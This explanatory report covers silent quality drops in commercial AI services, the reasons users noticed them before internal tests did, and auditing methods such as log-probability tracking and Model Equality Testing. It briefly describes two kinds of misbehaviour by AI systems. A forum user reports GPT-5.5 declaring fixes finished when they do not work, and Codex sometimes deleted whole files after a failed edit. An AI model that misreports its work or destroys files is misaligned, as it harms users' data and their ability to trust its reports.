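Still, a natural process would be very unlikely to stop so often at one number. The report also found smaller peaks around 1,034 and 1,552, and the three numbers are exactly 518 apart. Judging only from the arithmetic, the engine or the harness might divide reasoning into blocks of 512 tokens, a common block size in computing, and add six tokens to each.

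The best evidence that this hurts answers is a small test by another user, who gave GPT-5.5 the same hard problem ten times. The four runs that stopped at 516 tokens were all wrong, while the six that used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens were all right. If the stopping point had nothing to do with correctness, the four wrong answers would fall on exactly those four runs by chance once in 210 times. But the test used only one problem, chosen by someone who already suspected a fault.

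There are at least three possible explanations. OpenAI's system might cut off reasoning at a fixed budget, which would be a fault if the problem needed more. It might deliberately assign a small budget to questions it classifies as easy. Or GPT-5.5 might have learned to stop there during training, in which case the serving system is working correctly. Some users say that adding "THIS IS HARD" to the prompt restores longer reasoning. That could happen whether the system or the model underestimates the difficulty, so it doesn't help much in identifying which is responsible.

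The monthly figures are also inconclusive. The rate jumped from 4.25% in April to 53.30% in May, then fell to 35.84% in June. If the developer switched from older models to GPT-5.5 around the start of May, that could explain the jump without any change at OpenAI.

The clustering in this developer's records is fairly well established, but its cause has not been determined. The developer did not claim to have proved hidden truncation, and OpenAI had published no conclusion by 9 July.

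### GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning settings

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a "max" setting meant to give it "the most time to reason", according to *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. After the launch, some users complained that the highest setting used up their limits much faster than GPT-5.5 had.

OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux acknowledged that the most expensive settings had been too easy to select and that the company had not explained clearly enough how they affected users' limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that OpenAI reset those limits twice in one day. The company also began adjusting the default settings and the model menu to stop steering people towards unnecessarily expensive options.

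Users who relied on the default could therefore have got less reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol in July without changing anything. The change resembles Claude Code's move to medium effort in March. It is a deliberate choice about cost, and users who want more reasoning can select a higher setting.

It would be a different problem if OpenAI had temporarily reduced the amount of reasoning behind a setting without changing the setting's name. A user who selected "max" would then have got less reasoning than they expected, and selecting it again would not have helped. Sottiaux's remarks are about the defaults and the menu, so they don't show whether this happened. A user's impression that the model was thinking less doesn't show it either, because a changed default would give the same impression. Better evidence would be a drop in reasoning tokens on the same tasks, recorded by someone who kept the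 same setting throughout.

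## Why users noticed before internal tests did

User complaints led providers to many of these faults, sometimes while the providers' own monitoring showed nothing wrong. On 15 May 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, the "Tibo" who signed the Codex report, wrote that OpenAI was investigating complaints about GPT-5.5. He said the team had nothing conclusive yet and that "systems are healthy" (quoted on X by Altman, 2026). Sottiaux soon announced that the team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse answers in Codex, according to Editor J in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

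### How long the faults lasted

The table lists incidents that the providers have confirmed. The last column gives the number of days from the fault's introduction to the fix for the last affected model.

| Fault | Introduced | First complaints | Investigation opened | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: gibberish | 20 Feb 2024 | 20 Feb | 20 Feb | 21 Feb | 1 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 Aug 2025 | Early Aug | Late Aug | 4 Sept | 30 |
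| ChatGPT: GPT-5 router down | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 Aug | Not published | By 8 Aug | 1 |
| Claude: improbable tokens | 25 Aug 2025 | Not published | Late Aug | 2 Sept | 8 |
| Claude: missing top token | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | Not published | Late Aug | 12 Sept | 17 or 18 |
| Codex: language switches | Not published | Sept or Oct 2025 | 24 Oct | Early Nov | Unknown |
| Codex: missing library paths | 1 Oct 2025 | Not published | Not published | 9 Jan 2026 | 100 |
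| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 Mar 2026 | Soon after | Early Mar | 7 Apr | 34 |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 Mar 2026 | Not published | Already open | 10 Apr | 15 |
| Claude Code: word limit | 16 Apr 2026 | Not published | Already open | 20 Apr | 4 |
| Codex: worse GPT-5.5 | About 13 May 2026 | By 15 May | 15 May | 15 May | About 2 |

Anthropic first deployed the fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September. It did not reach customers on Amazon's Bedrock until 18 September, 44 days after the fault began.

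Accounts of the GPT-5.5 fix differ by a day, probably because of time zones. Pingoru's copy of OpenAI's status log, *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), dates the fix to 00:35 UTC on 16 May, about eight hours after OpenAI opened the incident. It was still the afternoon of 15 May in California. *Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also logged errors and delays in Codex on 13 May, around the time the 48 hours began. OpenAI hasn't said whether the two incidents were connected.

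Much of the delay in August 2025 came before Anthropic started looking for a fault. Users began complaining early in the month, and the company opened its investigation late that month. OpenAI announced its Codex investigation on 24 October 2025, 39 days after it launched gpt-5-codex, the model users had increasingly complained about.

The delay in 2026 had a different cause. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March, around the time it lowered the default effort. It released the other two harmful changes during the investigation, so the engineers were trying to diagnose a problem that kept changing.

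Faults with conspicuous symptoms seem to get fixed faster, but the pattern is fairly weak. Three of the faults produced output that anyone would recognise as broken. ChatGPT's gibberish lasted about a day and Claude's foreign characters lasted eight days, while Codex's language switches have no published start date. The other eight faults lasted between one and 100 days, with a median of about 16.

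The symptom's frequency probably matters too. A switch from English to Korean mid-sentence is as obvious as gibberish, but such switches affected fewer than 0.25% of Codex sessions. OpenAI found the bug in its code first and later connected it to the reports of language switching.

Some of the subtle faults that were fixed quickly also had special circumstances. The GPT-5 router had stopped working, which engineers could presumably see without reading any answers. Anthropic found the harm from the word limit within four days because it was already running extra tests. By the time GPT-5.5 got worse in May, OpenAI had promised a permanent team to monitor Codex's performance in real use, which may have helped. With only eleven incidents at two companies, it's hard to separate these effects.

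### Why Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Its engineers also try the model by hand, and the company releases the change to a small canary group first. Anthropic gave several reasons why these checks did not reveal the problems users were reporting in August 2025.

One reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a fault puts a stray character into 10% of the programs Claude writes. If Claude runs each program and uses the error messages to repair 90% of the broken ones, the score on a benchmark that checks only the final result falls by one point. But the user still gets a broken first attempt 10% of the time and has to wait for the repair.

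Anthropic's privacy rules made complaints harder to investigate because they restrict when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Someone who writes on Reddit that Claude was useless all afternoon may be describing a real fault, but an engineer can't simply open the conversation to look for it. The user also can't report which server answered, because the chat window doesn't show it.

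The complaints also didn't point to a single cause. Each fault had different symptoms and affected a different share of requests on each platform. Anthropic knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. When complaints spiked on 29 August, it did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change it had made that day, which seemed routine. Two other changes, deployed three or four days earlier, were also causing problems.

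Anthropic thought a more fundamental reason was that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and a model that samples its answers gets a slightly different set right each time. This variation can easily hide a small fault.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a healthy model answers 80% of questions correctly and a badly configured server lowers that to 60%. The 20-point drop is hypothetical, because Anthropic published no measure of how much worse the answers were. If 0.8% of requests reach such a server, as they did at the start of the Sonnet 4 routing error, average accuracy falls by 0.8% of 20 points, or 0.16 points, to 79.84%.

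To detect the fall, a tester could put one set of questions to the old system and another set to the new one. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of questions needed for each system is then roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the normal accuracy and $d$ is the fall, both written as fractions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With $p = 0.8$ and $d = 0.0016$, the tester needs 980,000 questions for each system.

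| Share of requests affected | Fall in average accuracy | Questions for each system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.05 points | About 10 million |
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 980,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | 2,450 |
| 100% | 20 points | Fewer than 100 |

The number of questions needed to detect a fall in score is inversely proportional to the square of the fall, so a fault that affects a twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many questions to detect. A benchmark of 500 questions would almost certainly miss the routing error at its original level, and would probably miss it even at 16%, the level of the worst hour. The score would fall by 3.2 points at that level, but the difference between two runs of 500 questions varies by about 2.5 points through chance alone.

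These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a tester who gives both systems the same questions needs fewer of them. Using the same questions removes the variation that comes from one set being harder than the other.

But test questions may also reach the bad servers less often than users' requests do, whereas the calculation assumes the rates are equal. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults like the load-balancing error, which suggests it wasn't doing so in August 2025. If the evaluations ran on separate, correctly configured servers, they would not have revealed the routing error, however many questions they included.

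### What one user can tell

An affected user can have a much better chance of detecting the bug than the benchmark does. With sticky routing, a user whose first request reaches a faulty server will probably get most later answers from it too. This user's case is then close to the bottom row of the table, where every answer comes from a faulty system.

Users also notice faults more easily in familiar work. Suppose someone uses Claude every day for routine edits that it gets right 98% of the time, and the fault lowers this to 78%. In a batch of 20 edits, the chance of three or more failures is 85% with the fault and 0.7% without it. A user who sees that many failures in one batch has good reason to think that something has changed.

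The provider has to judge the complaints of all its users together, and some people have a bad afternoon even when nothing is wrong. Suppose 100,000 people each give the model 20 tasks of mixed difficulty, and anyone who gets 12 or fewer good answers complains. At 80% accuracy, about 3.2% of people do that badly by chance. At 60% accuracy, 58% do. If routing is fully sticky, so that an affected user gets only bad servers, the complaints look like this:

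| Users affected | Complaints from affected users | Complaints from others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 0.8% | 500 | 3,200 | 3,700 |
| 16% | 9,300 | 2,700 | 12,000 |

When 0.8% of users are affected, complaints rise by about 14%, and only about one in eight comes from someone affected by the bug. A provider could reasonably mistake this for an ordinary bad week. When 16% are affected, complaints almost quadruple. This fits Anthropic's account, in which the first reports in early August were hard to distinguish from normal variation, but the increase later that month stood out.

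Complaints don't closely track how often a model fails. People who read that others are having trouble may start to notice failures they would otherwise have ignored, and many people who get bad answers never complain.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the Claude Code faults

Anthropic said users noticed the Claude Code problems of 2026 first mostly because of its testing conditions. Many employees were using a version of Claude Code meant for trying out new features, so the company learned less from their daily use about the version its customers had. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

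The bug that deleted old reasoning was particularly hard to detect. It started only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, which probably rarely happens in automated tests. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One, which affected only Anthropic's staff, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version.

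If the display change had also reached customers, the bug would not have affected most of their command-line sessions either. In that case, people who said Claude Code was fine and people who said it had lost its memory could both have been right.

The faulty code had also passed several human and automated reviews, along with tests of its individual parts and the whole program. The bug came from how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning worked together, so a reviewer who looked at only one of them could easily miss it. Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the same code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. So a reviewer could have found it, although reviewing changes already known to contain a bug is easier than checking every change a company makes. Anthropic didn't say how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised.

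Anthropic had measured a small loss before it lowered the effort setting, so in this case users were not the first to notice. The tests may still have understated the harm to people with unusually hard problems, because a small average loss can include a large loss on a few tasks.

Anthropic also found the harm from the word limit in its own tests, though it ran those tests because users had complained about other problems. The company credits its users with making the fixes possible, especially those who submitted feedback or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

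Some of the criticism concerned Anthropic's communication more than its testing. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) counts about seven weeks between the first change and the public explanation, and describes Claude Code as silently degraded throughout. That description is a little unfair, because Anthropic announced the lower effort setting inside the product and none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April.

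But silence makes complaints less useful as evidence. Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains told LeadDev that developers who hear nothing have to guess whether the problem is their code, their prompt, the model or the tools around it. They may report the wrong problem, or spend days changing their own code and report nothing.

### The Codex investigation

The Claude incidents show that user complaints can be right, but they are weak evidence of how often complaints are right. The Codex investigation of October 2025 is a better test because OpenAI searched for a cause at some length and published what it ruled out.

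The Codex team had seen no immediate problem in its own experience or its main product metrics. OpenAI still moved all its employees onto the same setup as its customers. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a system on or off for particular users. A small team spent the week only on proposing and testing possible causes. Engineers also sorted through more than 100 reports a day from an improved feedback command.

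Tibo concluded that no large issue could explain a consistent decline. The team had tested every version of the Codex command-line tool from 0.40 onwards and found no regression it considered worth reporting. It also found no problems when it tested two months of prompt changes and the web search option. People had complained that tasks took longer, but OpenAI's measurements showed that delays had become shorter over time.

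The search did find smaller problems, including the sampling bug, the older hardware and the loss of detail when Codex summarised its own summaries. Another involved Codex's file-editing tool. When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the whole file to rewrite it. If the user interrupted before the rewrite, or the rewrite failed, the file was lost. This was apparently rare, but someone who lost a file that way would probably remember it and might well conclude that Codex had become much worse.

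OpenAI's conclusion depends on its tests, which had at least one gap. The team tested Codex 0.43.0, the version in which the library paths first went missing. But the fault affected only computers that relied on particular settings, which the test machines probably didn't have. A sampling bug in fewer than 0.25% of sessions would also have been hard to detect with ordinary evaluations. There was probably no general decline, but some users had real faults that a search for one was likely to miss.

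Changes in how people used Codex may also explain some of the complaints. The number of turns and tokens in a typical session had stayed fairly steady, but someone who had connected more outside tools could get worse results from the same model and correctly report the decline.

### Complaints without a confirmed cause

People made similar complaints about GPT-4 in the second half of 2023. According to The Decoder, users accused OpenAI of making the model "dumber", and OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly after release.

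In July of that year, a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy on a test of recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. This seemed to support the users, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version that it wasn't. A model that can't recognise primes at all could produce both scores by changing its usual guess.

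The study also found that much less of GPT-4's code would run as written, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code that a program would have to remove first. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the model's behaviour had changed, which is different from a loss of ability, though either could stop a developer's program from working. The study compared two versions that OpenAI had released separately, so it is not evidence of a serving fault.

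A model can also seem to get worse when nothing has changed. In the example with 80% accuracy, about 7% of users would get at least 19 of their first 20 tasks right by luck, and most of them would do worse on the next 20. People who are impressed by a new model are more likely than others to have had such a start. They may also give the model harder work once they trust it, or change their own instructions and forget doing so.

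Altman suggested another explanation on the day of the GPT-5.5 complaints. He praised how seriously the Codex team takes complaints, then joked that users have sometimes just "got used to the current level of magic" and want more. This explanation is plausible in general, though convenient for the head of the company. In this case, the team found two issues within about a day of acknowledging the complaints.

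Many complaints are never confirmed or ruled out. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the model has stopped following instructions and declares fixes finished when they don't work. The user doesn't think the code or their way of working has changed, but admits having no solid evidence. The same complaint could come from someone whose requests reach a faulty server or from someone with a harder bug to fix.

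Others make claims that would be difficult to disprove. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user alleges that OpenAI switches Codex requests to a smaller model on its servers without returning any record of it. Another participant says that GPT-5.5 mini sometimes appeared in ChatGPT's data when a different model was selected, but had seen this only in ordinary chats and never in Codex. OpenAI could check a record like that, but no log could disprove the claim about Codex if the absence of a record also counts as evidence of switching.

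The subscriber in *Ask HN* did better because a log entry containing the name GPT-5.2 confirmed their impression that something had changed and made that impression useful to other people.

Laurenzo's study of Claude Code was also based on measurements, covering 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, according to LeadDev. It found that Claude had shifted from reading files before changing them to making edits sooner. Measuring behaviour like this can reveal a change faster than counting right and wrong answers, because a single session contains dozens of tool calls. However, Laurenzo may have blamed the wrong update. Users have been better at noticing changes than at identifying their causes.

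Providers have started to treat worse answers more like outages. OpenAI put the GPT-5.5 complaints on its status page in May. On 27 October 2026, it opened another incident, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of its API. The first notice described only "a potential issue" and gave no cause.

### Faults that never become public

The public record probably makes internal tests look worse than they are, because a company has little reason to write about a fault that its tests caught before release. Suppose a provider introduces 100 faults in a year, catches 95 in tests before release, and learns of the other five from user complaints. Someone reading its public postmortems would see only those five, all of which users found first.

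For example, Anthropic worked around a bug in December 2024 and apparently told nobody outside the company. Customers learned of it nine months later only because removing the workaround had exposed a different bug.

Companies may publish no more than a sentence about a fault, even one that reached users. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, mentions as an example of Codex's usefulness that staff used it to find "context rendering bugs" after strange cases began affecting users. OpenAI gives no dates and doesn't say what the bugs did or how many people they affected.

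The record also leaves out faults that neither users nor tests have detected. These faults are likely to have mild symptoms, affect few users, or affect people who have no earlier experience with the model to compare against. A new customer whose first request goes to a faulty server may conclude that the model isn't very good.

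## Detecting changed outputs and tracing the cause

To recognise a fault from changed answers, a tester has to know how much the answers vary when nothing is wrong. Sampling is random at ordinary temperatures, and even at temperature zero the answers vary because rounding depends on batch size.

### Variation at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

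Both answers are correct, so this is ordinary variation. But two of these replies picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time, so a test that required identical replies would constantly raise false alarms on a healthy server.

The variation disappears if the kernels always add numbers in the same order. Ordinary kernels size the pieces of a long sum to keep the whole chip busy, for example by dividing 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250. The Lab's kernels instead fix the size at 256 tokens, so the pieces are 256, 256 and 256 tokens long, with the remaining 232 in the last piece, however busy the server is. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

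But the kernels were slower. On one GPU running a much smaller model, ordinary vLLM produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds. The Lab's first version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM. The Lab attributes much of the slowdown to code that nobody had yet optimised.

A provider with deterministic kernels could run the same prompt on a trusted server and a new server, and treat any difference in output as a fault. This works only if both servers have the same type of chip and the same software. A company that serves one model on three kinds of chip would still need statistics to distinguish faults from rounding differences between chips.

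### The gap between training and serving

Rounding also causes trouble in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and a training program adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Developers often use a fast inference engine to write the answers and a separate training engine to adjust the weights. The two engines calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

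A common measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one engine gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the other gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

$$\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the two engines agree exactly. Thinking Machines Lab measured it while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. It stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes, as long as the training program corrected for the gap.

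Small differences per token add up over a long answer. If the log-probabilities differ by 0.001 per token on average, the total difference for a 4,096-token answer is about 4.1. The two engines' probabilities for the whole answer would then typically differ by a factor of about 60 ($e^{4.1}$).

When the training program did not correct for the gap, the model's scores collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the program weighted each answer by the ratio of the two engines' probabilities. It also went smoothly without that correction when the Lab made the engines match to the last bit, which reduced the divergence to zero. The test covered one model on one kind of task, so the collapse may not be typical.

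The same measurement could help a company check a new version of its inference engine. A serious fault in the logits should raise the divergence well above its usual level, even if the answers still look fine.

### Comparing two samples of replies

Most customers of a commercial API can see only its replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test they can use. The tester collects one sample of replies from the API and another from a trusted source, such as the published weights or the same API a month earlier. The test estimates whether both samples could have come from the same model with the same settings.

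It starts by measuring how similar two replies are, by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If $\bar{s}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two trusted replies, $\bar{s}_{QQ}$ between two API replies, and $\bar{s}_{PQ}$ between one of each, the distance between the samples is

$$\bar{s}_{PP} + \bar{s}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{s}_{PQ}$$

This will be close to zero if replies from different sources are as similar as replies from the same source.

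For example, suppose the prompt asks for a colour and a fruit. The trusted model replies "red apple", "red apple" and "red pear", while the API replies "blue apple", "blue plum" and "blue apple". Two replies from the same source match at two-thirds of their positions on average, and two from different sources at two-ninths. The distance is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} - 2 \times \tfrac{2}{9} = \tfrac{8}{9}$$

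or about 0.89.

A permutation test checks whether chance could produce such a distance. The tester shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates the distance. Here there are 20 ways to divide the six replies into a "trusted" three and an "API" three. Only the real division and its mirror image give a distance as large as 0.89, so chance would produce one that large 10% of the time. Even a complete switch from red to blue is therefore not convincing with three replies on each side.

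Gao and colleagues used 250 replies from each source, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts. Each prompt contained the start of a Wikipedia passage and an instruction to continue it for up to 50 tokens. The test compares only replies to the same prompt.

They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by storing the weights in fewer bits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. The median chance of detecting an alteration was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a change that most users would consider harmless. It nearly always detected when they swapped in a completely different model.

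In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) for four of Meta's Llama models. The outputs of eleven didn't match those of Meta's published weights at either 16-bit or 32-bit precision. The test's threshold was strict enough that they would expect fewer than one mismatch by chance. Each audit cost less than $1, and three audits of the cheapest endpoint cost less than two cents in total.

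All of Perplexity's endpoints failed. The outputs of its Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. In the published examples, Perplexity's replies are also less varied than those from Meta's weights, as they would be if the server used a lower temperature than the tester requested. These results are two years old, and the providers may have changed their systems many times since.

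The test can't distinguish a bug from a deliberate change, and a large distance between two endpoints doesn't always mean that one gives worse answers. On a coding benchmark, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a provider serves the unmodified model. Together AI had disclosed that it stored some weights in fewer bits, yet its endpoints passed every test. Perhaps it compressed only models outside the audit, or the test missed the difference. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, and say that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

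Intermittent faults are the hardest to detect. At the Sonnet 4 routing error's original rate of 0.8%, only about two of 250 replies would have come from a bad server. The distance also shrinks with the square of the affected share, so it would have been 0.0064% of the distance for a server that was always bad. Benchmarks miss rare faults for essentially the same reason.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave replies that differed detectably from OpenAI's on science and maths questions. The researchers warn that passing doesn't prove a provider is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts they used.

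### Tracking one token's probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These contain much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored endpoints very cheaply by sending the single letter "x", asking for one token in reply and recording the log probabilities of the top candidates for that token.

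Batching and hardware make these numbers fluctuate, so the method compares averages. If $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$ in the earlier requests, $\bar{b}_i$ is its average in the later ones, and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

A permutation test again determines whether the score is larger than chance would explain.

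Sending one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that the equivalent would cost $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with a 100-question algebra test. They compared all three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, with changes as small as one extra training step. They scored each method by how often it ranked an altered model as more suspicious than the original, so guessing would score 0.5.

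| Method | Score | Range of uncertainty | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The ranges for log probabilities and the algebra test overlap, so the evidence that tracking log probabilities is more accurate is much weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper.

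Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. These criteria make false alarms unlikely but miss small changes. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months.

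No provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes.

Chauvin and colleagues emphasise that 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. But about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host open-weight models, so most of the changes would have affected these models even if they changed no more often than others.

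Only 23% of the working endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also set a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Generating 16 tokens an hour would still cost less than $2 a year.

The method also can't identify the cause of a change, and a one-letter prompt can't reveal many of the faults described earlier. vLLM's error with Gemma 3's sliding window appears only when the text is longer than the window. The bug that dropped the most probable token acted after Claude had calculated its probabilities, so the reported numbers could have been normal.

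### Replaying a reply with the same random numbers

A tester who has the model's weights can check a reply token by token. The main obstacle is that sampling is random, so an unlikely token might come from a fault or from chance. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this uncertainty by giving the tester the same random numbers as the server.

Engines such as vLLM sample by adding a random number to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. With logit $u_i$, random number $g_i$ and temperature $T$, the total is

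$$u_i + T g_i$$

The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes this equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. A seed, the starting value for the random number generator, determines all of them, so a tester who knows the seed can work out which token the server should have picked.

In the earlier example of "The sky is", "blue" has a logit of 4, "clear" has 3 and the Thai greeting has 0. Suppose the seed produces random numbers of 0.20, 1.18 and −0.10, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 4.20, 4.18 and −0.10, so the server should choose "blue". If it chose "clear", the gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding. If it chose the Thai greeting, the gap would be 4.30, which is far too large to come from rounding.

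Karvonen and colleagues use this gap as a score, cap it and average it over many tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between healthy servers. The method almost perfectly distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original after 300 tokens. With a few thousand tokens, it could also detect a compressed key-value cache, a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in Llama 3.1 8B.

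The provider only has to sample as usual. The tester also has to run the model, but can process the whole reply at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

Small faults are harder to detect when the provider and the tester use different chips. For Qwen3-30B, the method had trouble detecting the small temperature change once the set of acceptable servers included two types of Nvidia GPU. Differences between the two types made fault-free results more varied, so the temperature change was harder to distinguish from normal variation.

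This method seems well suited to a bug like the one that dropped Claude's top token, because omitting a token that should have been chosen by a wide margin would produce a large score. Karvonen and colleagues also describe a variant that compares compressed copies of the model's internal numbers and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. But that variant checks only the calculations that come before sampling, so it would miss a fault in the sampling code.

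An outsider can use the token method on open-weight models by requesting replies at temperature zero, which makes the seed irrelevant. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could use it on their closed models, because it requires the weights. The companies could use it themselves. (One of the paper's six authors works at Anthropic.)

In principle, a provider could give customers a mathematical proof that it ran the right model without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that, with current methods, proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 41 days. Such a proof would also guard against a dishonest provider, but a trusted copy of the model is enough to find accidental bugs.

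### Moonshot's checks of Kimi K2 vendors

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model, so other vendors can sell access to it. Customers may blame the model for a vendor's mistakes, which gives Moonshot AI a reason to check vendors' servers. It created a public test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, after seeing large differences in how well vendors' versions called tools.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a test that replays a fixed set of conversations on each vendor's API. It measures whether the model calls a tool in the same conversations as it does on Moonshot's own API, and whether each call follows the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that on Moonshot's API, Kimi K2 made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 conversations with no formatting errors.

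The agreement measure is an F1 score, which is twice the number of conversations where both versions call a tool, divided by the sum of the two versions' totals. Suppose a vendor's model also calls tools in 1,286 conversations, but only 900 are the same ones. The totals match perfectly, but the F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 900}{1{,}286 + 1{,}286} \approx 0.70$$

because the vendor's model missed 386 calls and made another 386 that Moonshot's version didn't.

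Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to Moonshot's own version of the model. Even a vendor with no faults would probably score below 100%. Moonshot ran its November 2025 test of K2 Thinking at a temperature of 1, so two runs on the same server could produce different outputs.

A vendor can score poorly without having cut corners. When a developer tried to reproduce Moonshot's results using vLLM 0.11.0, the first run was so bad that the developer called it "broken". A vendor that installed the same version in good faith could have had the same problem.

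A newer version of the test covers more kinds of faults. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, long maths answers reveal key-value cache bugs and damage from compressed weights that short benchmarks miss. Image questions test whether the server prepares pictures correctly. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to models so they can test their systems before the models are released. It works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix the underlying bugs, and plans to keep a public ranking of vendors.

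These checks need far more computation than the statistical tests. The K2 Thinking test allowed up to 64,000 tokens per reply, compared with 50 in Gao and colleagues' main test. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, reduces this by using 2,000 conversations, half of Moonshot's set.

The original check also has weaknesses. It covers only tool calls, and its prompts are public, so a vendor could prepare for them. It treats Moonshot's own API as correct, so it can't detect a fault there. Moonshot also competes with the vendors it ranks, although they can check its results because the test is public.

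### Tracing a fault with Ekka

When an engine gives different answers, the fault could be in any of its hundreds of components. In about half of the resolved bugs that Gu and colleagues studied, developers looked for the cause by comparing the engine with another implementation of the same model. This is slow because the two programs may divide the same calculation differently. Ekka automates this comparison with a language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main tests.

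Ekka first runs the same prompts through both programs and records the output of every component. It then matches the components, which don't always correspond one to one. For example, Hugging Face's reference implementation calculates queries, keys and values (the vectors used in attention) in three components, while vLLM uses one. Components with the same name can also do different things. RotaryEmbedding calculates the position angles in one program and applies them in the other, so Ekka checks the code as well as the names.

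Next, the language model writes code that puts the two sets of numbers into the same shape, for instance by joining Hugging Face's three outputs into one. Ekka checks that the shapes match and prompts the model for a correction if they don't.

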